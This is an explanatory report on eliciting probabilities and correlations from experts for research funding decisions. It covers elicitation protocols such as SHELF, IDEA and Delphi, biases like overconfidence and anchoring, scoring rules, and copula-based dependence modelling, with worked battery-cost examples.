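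Percentiles work badly for small whole numbers. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) gives the example of an expert whose median for the number of diseased reefs, out of ten, is one. The only lower number she can give for her 5th percentile is zero, which would imply a 5% chance of a negative number of reefs. A funder who wants to know how many of three pilot plants will work should ask for the probabilities that none, one, two and all three will work.

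### A single success probability

When the outcome is simply success or failure, the interviewer can use the urn bet or a probability wheel instead of asking for percentiles. The wheel is a disc with a blue and an orange sector whose sizes he can change. To find the engineer's probability without asking her for a number, he has her choose between winning $100 if the project reaches its endpoint and winning $100 if the pointer stops on blue. With 50% of the wheel blue she chooses the wheel, so her probability of success is below 50%. With 10% blue she chooses the project, and with 30% she chooses the wheel again. With 20% she can't decide, so her probability of success is 20%.

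The wheel is less useful for long shots. A 1% sector is 3.6 degrees wide and hard to tell from a 2% sector, but the difference would double the expected payoff. Using an urn of 1,000 balls or breaking the project into stages works better. The expert's own stake in the project can also distort the bet. If she will lose her job when the project fails, $100 may be worth more to her after a failure, which makes the wheel more attractive than it should be.

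The expert can also give a range around her 20%. In their guide, Hemming and colleagues ask for the lowest plausible probability, then the highest, then the best guess. For a project that happens only once, though, no result could show that "10% to 40%" was right or wrong. Hanea and colleagues recommend asking for the range anyway, because it makes the expert consider evidence on both sides, and then using only the best guess in the calculations. They admit that this benefit is a sensible intuition that hasn't been tested enough. The range does have a clear meaning if the question is about a frequency, such as how many of 100 similar projects would succeed.

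### Turning three percentiles into a curve

A simulation that draws thousands of possible battery costs needs a full distribution, but the engineer has given only three points. The analyst usually chooses a family of curves and finds the curve in it that comes closest to those points. A common choice for costs is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve. It rules out negative costs and allows a few very high ones.

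A lognormal curve has two parameters, μ for its centre and σ for its spread. Its 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles have logarithms of μ − 1.28σ, μ and μ + 1.28σ. The logarithms of 80, 120 and 200 are 4.38, 4.79 and 5.30, so the analyst wants:

μ − 1.28σ = 4.38

μ = 4.79

μ + 1.28σ = 5.30

No pair of values satisfies all three equations. Least squares picks the pair that minimizes the sum of the squared errors, giving μ = 4.82 and σ = 0.36. The fitted percentiles are $79, $124 and $197, close to her answers but not equal to them. With only two percentiles, the curve would have fitted perfectly and would not have shown that the lognormal differs slightly from her view.

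The table compares this curve with a normal curve fitted to the same answers by least squares, and with a distribution that spreads the probability evenly between her percentiles. That distribution needs a lowest possible cost, which here is $40.

| Curve | Fitted 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles | Chance of a cost below $100 | Chance of a cost below $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | $79, $124, $197 | 27% | 0.5% |
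| Normal | $73, $133, $193 | 24% | 3.8% |
| Even spread | $80, $120, $200 | 30% | 2.5% |

The curves roughly agree at $100, which lies between her percentiles, but differ by a factor of seven at $50. If a battery below $50 were worth $10 billion, its expected value would be about $50 million with the lognormal and $380 million with the normal. The engineer said nothing that favours either figure. Hanea and Nane point out that a fitted curve adds information that may not match the expert's views. The even spread adds less, but the analyst still had to choose the $40. The facilitator can at least read the two probabilities, 0.5% and 3.8%, back to the engineer and ask which is closer to what she thinks.

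Analysts also need to know whether an expert's "best guess" is the most likely value, the median or the mean, because these differ when the distribution is lopsided. *Health Opportunity Costs* asked for the most likely value because people generally find it easier to give than the other two. The most likely cost on the lognormal curve is $109, and an analyst who treated that as the median would make the battery look cheaper than the engineer believes it is.

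### Four protocols

Whoever runs an elicitation with several experts must decide whether the experts may talk to each other. The four best-known protocols all begin by collecting each expert's answers privately and differ mainly in what happens next.

In Roger Cooke's classical model, the experts may discuss what the questions mean beforehand, but they never see one another's answers. The analyst writes seed questions, whose answers she knows or will soon learn. The facilitator puts these and the real questions to each expert in the same format, usually asking for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. The analyst scores the seed answers for calibration and for the narrowness of the ranges, then uses the scores as weights in a linear pool, which is a weighted average of the experts' distributions. Experts with very poor calibration get no weight. The experts agree to the weighting rule in advance,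 which makes it harder to complain about the result.

Good seed questions are hard to find. Hanea and Nane think the best ones are about figures that nobody has seen yet, in the same field as the real questions. In their example, a panel that meets in November to judge vaccination rates in 2030 gets seed questions about recent rates that the World Health Organization will publish in December. The model assumes that people who do well on seed questions will also do well on the real ones. Grigore and colleagues doubt this, at least when the seed questions are about existing data, because recalling data is different from judging the unknown.

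*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) describes the steps of the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which relies heavily on discussion. The facilitator trains the experts, who then declare their interests and describe the evidence they are relying on. Each expert privately writes down a minimum, a maximum, a median and two quartiles. The facilitator fits curves to these values, shows them to the group and leads a discussion of the differences. The group then agrees on a single curve and revises it after seeing what it implies.

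Full agreement may be impossible, so the facilitator asks the experts what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing the whole discussion. An expert who still thinks that batteries will cost $90 can accept that such an observer would give some weight to $150. Using SHELF means assuming that experts gain more from pooling their evidence than they lose by influencing each other, and that the facilitator can stop a forceful expert from deciding the answer.

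The IDEA protocol has discussion without consensus. Its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert privately gives a lowest value, a highest value, a best guess and a confidence, usually from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies in the range. The analyst rescales all the ranges to the same confidence, often 80%. If L is the lowest value, B the best guess and C the stated confidence, the new lower limit is:

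B − (B − L) × 80/C

An engineer gives a best guess of $120 and is 60% confident that the value lies between $90 and $180. Rescaling this range to 80% confidence gives a lower limit of 120 − 30 × 80/60 = $80 and an upper limit of 120 + 60 × 80/60 = $200. The experts see everyone's rescaled ranges under code names, discuss the differences and then privately answer again. The analyst averages the second answers. The exercise can run by email and takes two to six weeks.

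Hemming and colleagues' guide includes an example about starfish on one reef. All but one of the experts gave a best guess of 0.5 or less, but the remaining guess was so high that the group's average was 10.16. After the discussion, three people changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true figure of 0.14.

Delphi, the oldest of the four, keeps the experts apart but lets them read each other's arguments. *Review of SEE guidelines* tabulates the European Food Safety Authority's version, in which experts answer individually and remotely. The facilitator can send the panel's judgements and reasons back anonymously, and the experts revise their answers over further rounds. The analyst then averages the distributions with equal weights, so the experts don't need to reach the consensus that early Delphi studies sought. The exchanges are slower and less detailed than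 face-to-face discussion.

### Comparing the protocols

Williams and colleagues directly compared three ways of combining experts' judgements, which few studies have done. Three doctors who were helping to plan a trial of a test for motor neurone disease answered questions whose answers the researchers knew. The researchers combined the doctors' separate answers with equal weights and with the classical model's weights, and also ran a SHELF session on the same questions. All three methods did better than the individual doctors, and SHELF did best. In a thesis on the same case study, Williams ranked SHELF and the classical model above the other methods.

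Three experts are too few to support firm conclusions. Some of SHELF's advantage may come from giving people a second look at each question, since the group produces its curve after members answer privately. The comparison did not include Delphi because the same group cannot do both Delphi and SHELF at once.

The reef study tested IDEA by itself. Of the 44 people who changed any of their best guesses after the discussion, 36 became more accurate overall. The typical group's 80% ranges contained the true value 69% of the time before the discussion and 77% after it. But the study had no control group that answered twice without a discussion, so the improvement may have had another cause. Participants showed little sign of following the crowd, and the typical participant changed only three of 13 best guesses.

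Hanea and colleagues know of no experiment large enough to rank the protocols. For a research portfolio, practical limits may determine which one to use. A panel that has to agree on 75 success probabilities, for 25 projects at three funding levels, would need four or five days at 15 to 20 questions a day. It would be more realistic to collect private answers for most projects and hold a workshop only for the few where experts disagree and a lot of money is at stake.

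### Language models in the expert's chair

An analyst could put the same questions to a large language model, which would answer all 75 in minutes without tiring. Its calibration is harder to check than a person's, because the answers to seed questions about past data may be in its training text. The seed questions must instead be about figures published after its training ended, and the model must not be able to look them up.

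Asking one model many times also doesn't create a panel. If 90% of the variance in its errors is common to all its answers, averaging ten answers removes only 9% of the error variance, by the formula used above for human experts. A model trained on the published energy surveys may also reproduce their experts' opinions, so adding it to the panel could count those experts twice. A model is safer to use before the session, when an analyst can use it to find different readings of a draft question and then have subject specialists check the wording.

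## Biases in expert judgement and attempts to correct them

A battery engineer who understands the question and answers honestly can still be biased, meaning that they err in a predictable direction. *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2015) distinguishes cognitive biases, which come from how people process information, from motivational biases, which come from wanting a particular outcome or conclusion.

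Experts have cognitive biases too. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* cites a 1971 survey in which mathematical psychologists trusted small samples too much. But most of the classic experiments on bias gave puzzles to students, so they are better evidence of a bias's direction than of its size among experts such as battery engineers.

### Ranges that are too narrow

Overconfident experts state ranges that are too narrow. They tend to start with the outcome they expect, think of evidence for it, and stop before seriously considering the extremes. In a 2007 study described in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020), Budescu and Du found that people's 90% ranges were too narrow, their 70% ranges about right and their 50% ranges too wide.

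Suppose that the engineer's 80% ranges contain the true value only half the time. An analyst who knew this could take the lognormal curve fitted to her battery costs, keep its centre, and widen it until her range covered 50% of the probability instead of 80%. Her chances of success would change as follows:

| Endpoint | Chance from her own range | Chance after widening |
|---|---|---|
| Below $50 | 0.5% | 9% |
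| Below $100 | 27% | 37% |
| Below $150 | 70% | 61% |
| Below $200 | 91% | 76% |

Overconfident experts assign too low a probability to difficult endpoints and too high a probability to easy ones. If a battery below $50 were worth $10 billion, correcting for overconfidence would raise its expected value from about $50 million to $900 million. A funder who relied on the engineer's own range would neglect long shots and underestimate the variance of the portfolio.

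### Anchors and memorable examples

Anchoring is the tendency to start from a number and adjust too little. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. If battery experts reacted as strongly, a briefing that mentioned a price of $150 instead of $90 would raise their median estimate by about $22. They would probably react less because they know the market, but a real price is relevant, unlike the number on a wheel, so they have more reason to stay close to it.

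The direction of the error depends on the anchor. Today's high battery prices make a cheap battery look less likely, while a funder's ambitious target makes it look more likely. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt suggest avoiding anchors, giving experts several conflicting ones, or choosing experts with different anchors.

A similar bias affects payoffs. People who divide weights among several criteria tend to make them too equal. With the infectious disease foundation's weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, the vaccine scored 66 points and the study of animal viruses scored 52, but with equal weights the virus study would score 67 and the vaccine 40. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend ranking the criteria first, then asking how many times more important one is than another.

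Availability is the tendency to judge something more likely because examples come to mind easily. In *Availability* (1973), Tversky and Kahneman played people lists of men's and women's names. Each list had slightly more names of one sex, but the names of the other sex were more famous. Of 99 people, 80 wrongly thought the list had more names of the sex with the more famous names.

Availability bias may lead an engineer who has just watched a well-known battery company go bankrupt to put the chance of success too low, and one who remembers a celebrated breakthrough to put it too high. Werner and colleagues point out that it can also lead experts to see correlations that don't exist. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt report that laypeople and experts alike think of only a few of the possible hypotheses, so a panel may overlook some of the ways a project could fail and give them no probability.

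### Ignoring how earlier projects went

A base rate is the frequency of an outcome among similar cases. Kahneman and Tversky, in *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), gave people short personality sketches and asked how likely it was that each described an engineer. They told one group that the sketches came from 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and another that they came from 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. The first group's average answer was 55% and the second's was 50%. For a sketch that fitted both professions equally well, the answers should have matched the base rates of 70% and 30%.

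Research proposals are a bit like those sketches, since each contains vivid details about one case. Suppose that 15% of similar projects succeed. A promising laboratory result turns up in 80% of the projects that go on to succeed, but also in 30% of those that fail. The chance of success given such a result is:

(0.15 × 0.8) / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.3) = 32%

An expert who considered only the laboratory result, as if success and failure had been equally likely beforehand, would say 73%. When most projects in a field fail, experts who neglect the base rate overestimate the probability of success.

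People also tend to underestimate how long their own work will take, an error called the planning fallacy. They imagine the steps of their plan and pay little attention to how long similar work took before. Buehler, Griffin and Ross, in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average the students predicted 34 days and took 56. Their average prediction if everything went as badly as possible was still only 49 days.

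A research team that started a five-year project in 2027 and ran late by the same proportion would finish in 2035 instead of 2032. A success probability is always the probability of success by some date, so the planning fallacy inflates experts' estimates even when they are right that the technology will eventually work.

### Chains of conditions

Many projects succeed only if several things all go right, and people overestimate the chance of that. In a 1973 experiment, Maya Bar-Hillel let people bet either on drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag in which 90% were red, putting the marble back each time. Most preferred the seven draws, although their chance of winning was 0.9⁷, or 48%. Each draw looked safe, and people did not lower their estimate of the overall chance enough to account for needing seven.

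An expert who judges a long project as a whole will probably make the same mistake and overestimate its chance of success. Asking for the probability of each stage and multiplying them removes the error in combining the stages, but not any optimism about individual stages. If the expert on the carbon-capture liquid had overestimated the probability of each of her three stages by ten percentage points, the overall probability would have been 43% instead of 28%.

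### Experts who gain from the money

An expert whose own field will receive the funding has a reason to call its projects promising. Werner and colleagues describe motivational biases as conscious. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt disagree, because people underestimate how long software projects will take even when nobody is pressing them and they gain nothing from a low figure. If they are right, an honest expert can have the bias, and asking her to be truthful won't remove it. Motivation can also make estimates more pessimistic, since environmental risk analysts often choose cautious assumptions on purpose.

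The US Department of Energy, which must by law submit yearly estimates of its programmes' benefits, is the standard example in research funding. These estimates often relied on assumptions from the programmes' own offices. Chan and Diaz Anadon complain that managers had an incentive to exaggerate, and that the practice damaged trust among the Department's technical experts and between those experts and Congress.

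Trust could break down if offices exaggerated their estimated benefits. If every office doubled its estimates, the ranking of programmes would stay the same, although the whole budget would look too small. If only some offices did so, they would take money from the rest. Congress could halve every estimate to compensate, but that would penalise the honest offices and give them a reason to exaggerate too.

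However, the complaint is based on incentives rather than on a comparison of the offices' estimates with later results. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt also found only anecdotal evidence that people skew their estimates towards an option they favour.

One argument for consulting the people closest to the work is that they know the most about it. Chan and Diaz Anadon accept that programme staff have detailed knowledge, including proprietary information that an outside panel might never see. *Past speculations of the future*, a review of forecasts about health technologies, cites research in which greater expertise improved accuracy. But it also cites Tichy's analysis of German and Austrian technology surveys from the 1990s, in which experts who rated themselves most knowledgeable were more optimistic than those who rated themselves somewhat lower. As with the sugar researchers in the biofuels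 study, their optimism alone doesn't prove them wrong.

The reply is a better argument for using insiders' evidence than for letting them set the probabilities. Programme staff could give test results, costs and known obstacles to engineers who have no claim on the budget, and those engineers would then estimate the probabilities. The staff could correct factual mistakes afterwards. Outsiders may also have interests, particularly if they work on a rival technology, so the panel should include people with different stakes.

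### What training and better questions achieve

Training has a measurable but limited effect on bias. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, tested 71 analysts who assess threats such as floods and pandemics for a European government, and 118 master's students. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The training took about 40 minutes and combined a talk on biases with a group exercise based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

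The bias scores, which ran from 0 to 1, fell in both groups, but the analysts' averages stayed above 0.35 and the students' above 0.45. Nobody took both tests without the training, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The tests measured how people choose evidence, not how well they estimate probabilities. Both groups thought themselves less biased than the average person, but these self-ratings were unrelated to their actual confirmation bias, so a facilitator learns little by asking experts how biased they are.

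Evidence on forecasting comes from tournaments, in which people predict events and organisers score their predictions. Paal concludes in *Two directions for research on forecasting* that methods tested in tournaments reliably improve accuracy in several domains. In a geopolitical tournament, for instance, probability training improved participants' calibration. The training encouraged them to consider comparable past cases and to average several estimates.

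Asking for the extremes first, a standard step in elicitation, has much weaker support. In three experiments with 550 people, Mandel and colleagues asked one group for a best estimate before a range and another for the range first. The order made no significant difference in eight of nine tests, and calibration did not improve. The step takes little effort, but analysts cannot rely on it to correct overconfidence.

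Changing what the interviewer asks for may do more to reduce overconfidence. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt cite two experimental studies, by Seaver and colleagues and by Abbas and colleagues, in which people were less overconfident when they gave probabilities for fixed values than when they gave values for fixed percentiles. People who assign a probability to every part of a scale, as in the roulette method, also tend to produce better calibrated ranges than people who state a range directly. Many guidelines recommend asking for percentiles, which may make experts' ranges too narrow. An interviewer could ask the engineer for her percentiles and later for the chance that the cost will be below $60 or above $250, then ask her to resolve any conflict between her answers.

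Counterfactual prompts ask the expert to explain how she might be wrong. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people answer general knowledge questions and write down reasons for or against their answers. Calibration improved somewhat when people wrote reasons against their answers, but not when they wrote reasons in favour. So asking an optimist "Why might this battery never reach $80?" is more useful than asking "Why do you think it will?" A similar prompt reduces anchoring. In work by Chapman and Johnson, cited by Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, an anchor affected people less after they thought about how the thing they were estimating differed from it.

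### Feedback and incentives

Weather forecasters learn almost every day whether they were right, and practice questions can give other experts similar feedback. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* gives a first-hand account of a calibration course in which two newcomers began grossly overconfident and were perfectly calibrated on the final set of questions. Two people are too few to generalize from, and a short test can be misleading. Someone whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 75% of the time will still get nine or more out of ten questions right about a quarter of the time.

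It is unclear how far practice on general-knowledge questions improves forecasts about, for example, batteries in 2035. An expert who makes ten-year forecasts may not get enough feedback during her career to learn from it. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* suggests that such slow feedback may partly explain the poor record of *MIT Technology Review*'s predictions.

A scoring rule pays people according to how close their stated probabilities were to what happened. A common one sets a penalty of (r − x)², where r is the stated probability and x is 1 for success and 0 for failure. People minimise their expected penalty under this rule by stating the probability they believe. For example, an engineer who believes the chance of success is 20% and says so expects a penalty of 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. If she says 50%, the penalty will be 0.25 whatever happens.

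But her other interests may outweigh the penalty. If each full point of penalty costs her $1,000, exaggerating from 20% to 50% costs her $90 on average, which is trivial compared with a $5 million research grant. A scoring rule also can't correct a sincere mistake. Tversky and Kahneman found that paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect of the wheel.

Hypothetical bets, such as those used to check an expert's percentiles, can expose some errors without any payment. An expert should be indifferent between winning a prize if a cost turns out above her median and winning the same prize if it turns out below. According to Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, most experts strongly prefer one side, and it is then easy to persuade them to move the median.

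Many research questions never get an answer against which analysts could score forecasts, especially questions about budgets that no government adopts. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tried rewarding people for predicting other forecasters' predictions. In an experiment on questions that did have answers, people randomly assigned to this method were as accurate as those under an ordinary scoring rule, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. The method could work badly in a close-knit research field, because an expert who knows that her colleagues are too optimistic would earn more by matching their optimism than by correcting it.

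Eminent experts may not want their forecasts scored. In Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock argues that high-status forecasters have little to gain from giving explicit numbers, because the best they can do is tie and they lose status if they are wrong.

### Errors that need outside data or other experts

Training works best on errors that people recognise once someone points them out. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt include neglecting base rates and misjudging the probability of a chain of events among these, because a facilitator can demonstrate the logic and ask experts to judge each part separately. They consider overconfidence, anchoring, availability and all motivational biases hard to correct. Training and practice can reduce overconfidence but seldom remove it.

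Even an easy correction may require facts the expert doesn't have. She can learn in ten minutes to start from a base rate, but someone still has to find out how many similar projects succeeded. Correcting the planning fallacy depends even more on outside data. The students' pessimistic predictions were also too short, so asking for a worst case would not have fixed their schedules, though a record of how long earlier theses took might have.

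A funder cannot correct for optimism simply by making every estimate more pessimistic. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, found that both experts and statistical models had underestimated progress in almost all the energy technologies they checked, so this correction would have made those forecasts worse.

When an expert has left out factors she knows little about, the remedy is to involve people who understand them. For example, a battery chemist may give a narrow cost range because she has thought carefully about electrodes but hasn't considered import duties. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, propose going back and forth between technical experts and people who understand technology adoption and public policy, and combining their judgements.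 In a pilot study, forecasters who were briefed on policy, economic and social factors that could affect a technology's future gave wider ranges than those who received no help.

Experts' ranges are often too narrow, so wider ranges are plausibly an improvement, but they are not always better. One standard score for an 80% range is its width plus ten times the distance by which the true value falls outside it, and lower scores are better. Suppose a briefing leads the chemist to widen her range from $80–$200 to $60–$260. If the battery ends up costing $150, her score worsens from 120 to 200. If it costs $250, the wider range still scores 200, while the old one would have scored 120 + 10 × 50 = 620. Whether the briefing improved the forecasters' scores overall depends on costs that nobody knew when they answered.

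## Obtaining correlations between projects

*Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) treats dependence as a property of an expert's beliefs, because an expert's ranges for separate quantities don't reveal how she thinks they are related. For example, two engineers could give the same ranges for the costs of grid batteries and car batteries in 2030, even if one would expect cheap car batteries on learning that grid batteries were cheap and the other thinks the two costs are unrelated.

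The interviewer has to settle the estimates for each project before asking how the projects are related. Suppose an expert says that car batteries would have a 60% chance of success if grid batteries succeeded. This implies a positive correlation if her original estimate for car batteries was 40%, but a negative one if it was 70%. Werner and colleagues warn in their guide to such interviews that experts who haven't agreed on the separate estimates will each start from their own, so the analyst can't combine their answers.

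### Ways of asking

| Format | Example question | Answer if the costs are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct correlation | What is the rank correlation between the cost of grid batteries and the cost of car batteries? | 0 |
| Verbal scale | How strong is the relation between the two costs, from 1 (very strong negative) to 7 (very strong positive)? | 4 |
| Conditional probability | Suppose grid batteries cost more than your median. How likely are car batteries to cost more than your median for them? | 50% |
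| Conditional percentile | Suppose grid batteries cost your 90th percentile. At what percentile of your range do you expect car batteries to be? | 50th |
| Same side | How likely are the two costs to fall on the same side of their medians, both above or both below? | 50% |

An analyst can put a correlation that an expert states directly into the model unchanged, but the expert has to understand what a correlation of, say, 0.6 means. If the expert uses a verbal scale instead, the analyst has to convert the answer to a number. On the seven-point scale, the analyst can convert a score of S to a correlation of (S − 4)/3. A score of 6 then becomes 0.67, although the expert who chose it may have had 0.4 in mind.

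Words can also stand for conditional probabilities. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, a method from industrial safety, uses them to estimate how likely a second error is after a first:

P(second error, given the first) = (1 + K × P)/(1 + K)

P is the chance of the second error by itself, and K is 1 for high dependence, 6 for medium and 19 for low. If P is 10%, the chance rises to 55% under high dependence, 23% under medium and 14.5% under low. An analyst could use the same scale for project failures.

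When projects either succeed or fail, the conditional question becomes "Given that A succeeded, how likely is B to succeed?" In the earlier portfolio example, project A has a 20% chance of success and project B has a 50% chance. An expert might say that B's chance would be 75% if A succeeded. The probability that both succeed is then 0.2 × 0.75 = 15%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.25.

The analyst converts a conditional percentile to a rank correlation with a straight-line rule, dividing the answer's distance from 50 by the stated percentile's distance from 50. If an engineer expects car batteries to be at their 70th percentile when grid batteries are at their 90th, the rank correlation is 20/40 = 0.5.

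The same-side question must have the same answer as the conditional question about medians. If both costs exceed their medians 35% of the time, both must also fall below them 35% of the time, so they are on the same side 70% of the time. The cost of grid batteries exceeds its median 50% of the time, and the other cost is also above its median in 70% of those cases (35% out of 50%). An interviewer can ask both questions and ask the expert to explain any difference. Werner and colleagues argue in their review that the same-side question deserves more attention than it has had.

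### From one answer to a joint distribution

A simulation requires the probability of every combination of costs, and an answer of 70% doesn't determine most of them. Analysts can supply the rest with a copula, a function that joins separate distributions into one joint distribution. A copula works with percentiles instead of dollars, so choosing one doesn't change the range that the engineer gave for either battery.

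With the normal copula, the computer draws two numbers from bell curves that have a correlation of r. It finds the percentile of each number, then reads off the cost at that percentile from the engineer's own curve. If the first number is one standard deviation above average, it is at the 84th percentile, and the grid battery costs $178 on the lognormal curve fitted to her answers. Under this copula:

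chance of the same side = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

An answer of 70% therefore gives r = sin(0.2π), or about 0.59. The corresponding rank correlation, (6/π) × arcsin(r/2), is slightly lower at 0.57.

The same formula applies to the concordance probability, which compares two random draws from a population. For example, an expert could be asked how likely the taller of two randomly chosen men is to be the heavier too. An answer of 0.7 again gives an r of about 0.59. The question is natural for heights and weights but awkward for a research project that will run only once.

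Copulas that agree in the middle can differ greatly at the extremes. The Clayton copula ties low values together more closely than high ones, but an analyst can set it to give the same 70% chance that both costs fall on the same side of their medians. If grid batteries turn out to be in the cheapest 5% of the engineer's range, the chance that car batteries are in the cheapest 5% of theirs is about 30% with the normal copula and 60% with the Clayton copula. (It would be 5% if the costs were independent.) For a funder hoping for a breakthrough in both, the estimated chance is therefore about twice as high with the Clayton copula, though the engineer has said nothing to favour either copula.

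The remedy is to ask the expert about the extremes as well. Werner and colleagues complain that many studies don't justify their choice of copula, and cite the popularity of the normal copula in financial modelling before the crash as an example of poor practice.

### Impossible answers

Correlations between yes-or-no outcomes have limits that few experts would guess. Suppose A has a 10% chance of success and B has a 50% chance. Both can't succeed more often than A does, so the chance of two successes is at most 10%. Under independence it would be 5%, so the covariance is at most 0.05. Dividing by √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.15 gives the highest possible correlation:

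0.05/0.15 = 0.33

The lowest possible correlation here is −0.33, when the two projects never both succeed. The highest is 0.33, when A never succeeds without B. An expert who says 0.5, which sounds moderate, has given an impossible answer. Direct and verbal questions therefore work better for costs than for outcomes that are either success or failure.

Conditional probabilities have limits too. If project B has a 50% chance of success and project A has a 10% chance, A's chance of success given that B succeeds can't exceed 20%. The interviewer can state this limit before asking, but doing so may make the question harder to understand, and some experts will probably take the limit as a hint about the answer.

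Answers that are each possible can still conflict when the analyst puts them into a matrix. Suppose that an expert gives the cost of grid batteries a correlation of 0.8 with the cost of car batteries and 0.8 with the cost of home batteries. She then says that car and home batteries are unrelated. If both follow grid batteries so closely, they must also be related to each other. The lowest possible correlation between them is:

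0.8 × 0.8 − √[(1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.8²)] = 0.28

The correlations must not give any weighted sum of the three costs a negative variance. If each cost is scaled to have a variance of 1, the expert's figures imply a variance of −0.56 for the car cost plus the home cost minus 1.6 times the grid cost, so no simulation can produce costs with these correlations.

An analyst can repair the matrix in several ways. Raising the zero to 0.28 keeps the two strong correlations. Shrinking all three correlations by the same factor until the matrix is possible gives 0.71, 0.71 and 0, which keeps car and home batteries uncorrelated. These repairs imply different things about batteries, but software that finds the nearest possible matrix selects a repair by mathematical distance. It is better to show the expert the conflict and ask which answer she would change.

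### Which format works

Clemen, Fischer and Winkler compared six elicitation formats in an experiment published in 2000. According to Werner and colleagues, the participants were MBA students with basic statistical training, who judged relations such as those between height and weight, or between share prices and stock indices. Asking directly for a correlation was the most accurate method and gave more coherent answers than other formats. The verbal scale also did well. Asking for conditional probabilities came fourth in accuracy and was among the worst for coherence. Asking for a joint probability, the chance that both quantities fall within stated parts of their ranges, was the least accurate. Participants found conditional and joint probabilities the hardest to judge.

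The success of asking people directly for a correlation may depend on how familiar they are with the quantities. Most people have seen that taller men tend to be heavier, but nobody has seen the costs of 2030 batteries vary together. Other researchers cited in the review found that trained statisticians struggled to estimate correlations, even with scatterplots to look at. Weather forecasters, who get frequent feedback on correlations, have learned to judge them accurately.

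In a different experiment, Revie and colleagues (2010) compared methods of eliciting correlations, using pairs of quantities such as male and female life expectancy. In the best method, participants said how their estimate of one quantity would change if they learned the other. In the worst, they said how much their uncertainty would shrink, which led many to report a zero or negative correlation when all the true ones were positive. Revising an estimate for car batteries after learning that grid batteries will cost $90 is closer to what engineers do at work than judging the width of a distribution.

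Morales-Nápoles, Hanea and Worm (2014), in *Experimental results about the assessments of conditional rank correlations by experts*, tested a harder problem. They asked nine graduate students and five researchers to judge how sulphur dioxide emissions from groups of power stations were related to fine particles in the air in Alabama, and gave them a large data set a week beforehand. They had fitted one model to real measurements and changed the correlations in a second model, making one of them negative.

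Half the participants answered conditional questions about the first model and direct questions about the second, and the other half did the reverse. In one conditional question, participants estimated how many of the samples with high emissions from one group of stations also had high particle levels. Later questions added conditions until emissions from five groups were high at once. In the direct questions, participants estimated one correlation, then the ratio of each further correlation to the first.

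| Average error in the correlation | Direct questions and ratios | Conditional questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model fitted to real data | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Model with changed correlations | 0.46 | 0.49 |

Direct questions did better only when the relations made physical sense, which suggests that people were drawing on their knowledge of pollution as well as the data. Even the best result, an error of 0.23, was poor for a portfolio model, since it is almost as large as the correlation of 0.25 between projects A and B in the earlier example. The advantage of direct questions is also less certain than it looks from the table. Werner and colleagues report that the three most accurate participants had used direct questions, but that conditional questions did better when the results were averaged another way.

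Morales-Nápoles and colleagues also found that people who gave well calibrated ranges were not necessarily good at judging dependence. A later study of Dutch rainfall, described in the 2017 review, had the same result. An analyst who weights experts by their answers to seed questions about single costs therefore has little reason to apply the same weights to their correlations. Averaging the judgments of experts who disagree can also create a correlation that none of them stated.

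Analysts often use conditional probabilities despite these results. About 61% of the review's 53 case studies used a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows can represent causes and effects. The network's parameters can be conditional probabilities, so analysts can enter the experts' answers directly, without making an assumption about copulas.

### Mistakes in judging dependence

The best-known mistake is to confuse the probability of A given B with the probability of B given A. Doctors have confused the chance of a positive X-ray in a patient who has cancer with the chance of cancer in a patient who has a positive X-ray. Suppose project A has a 30% chance of success and project B has a 50% chance. An expert thinks B would have a 60% chance if A succeeded, which implies a correlation of 0.13. If she gives that 60% when asked for the chance of A given B, the implied correlation is 0.65.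 Both answers are within the feasible limits, so checking the limits wouldn't catch the error.

Asking for the conditional probability in both directions would expose an inconsistency, because the chance of A times the chance of B given A must equal the chance of B times the chance of A given B. This expert gave A a 30% chance, B a 50% chance, and B given A a 60% chance, so her chance of A given B should be 0.3 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 36%. The interviewer can also ask for counts instead of probabilities: "Imagine 100 futures in which A succeeds. In how many does B succeed as well?" This wording makes it clearer which project's success she should assume.

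People also give higher conditional probabilities when they see the condition as a cause of the event. In 1980, Tversky and Kahneman asked 165 people whether it is more likely that a girl has blue eyes if her mother does, or that a mother has blue eyes if her daughter does. The two are equally likely if blue eyes are equally common in both generations, and 75 people said so. But 69 chose the first and only 21 chose the second. An expert who pictures grid batteries leading to better car batteries may likewise overstate the relation between them. She may also miss a relation if she looks only for causes of this kind. For example, two competing batteries may not influence each other, but both may become expensive when the price of lithium rises.

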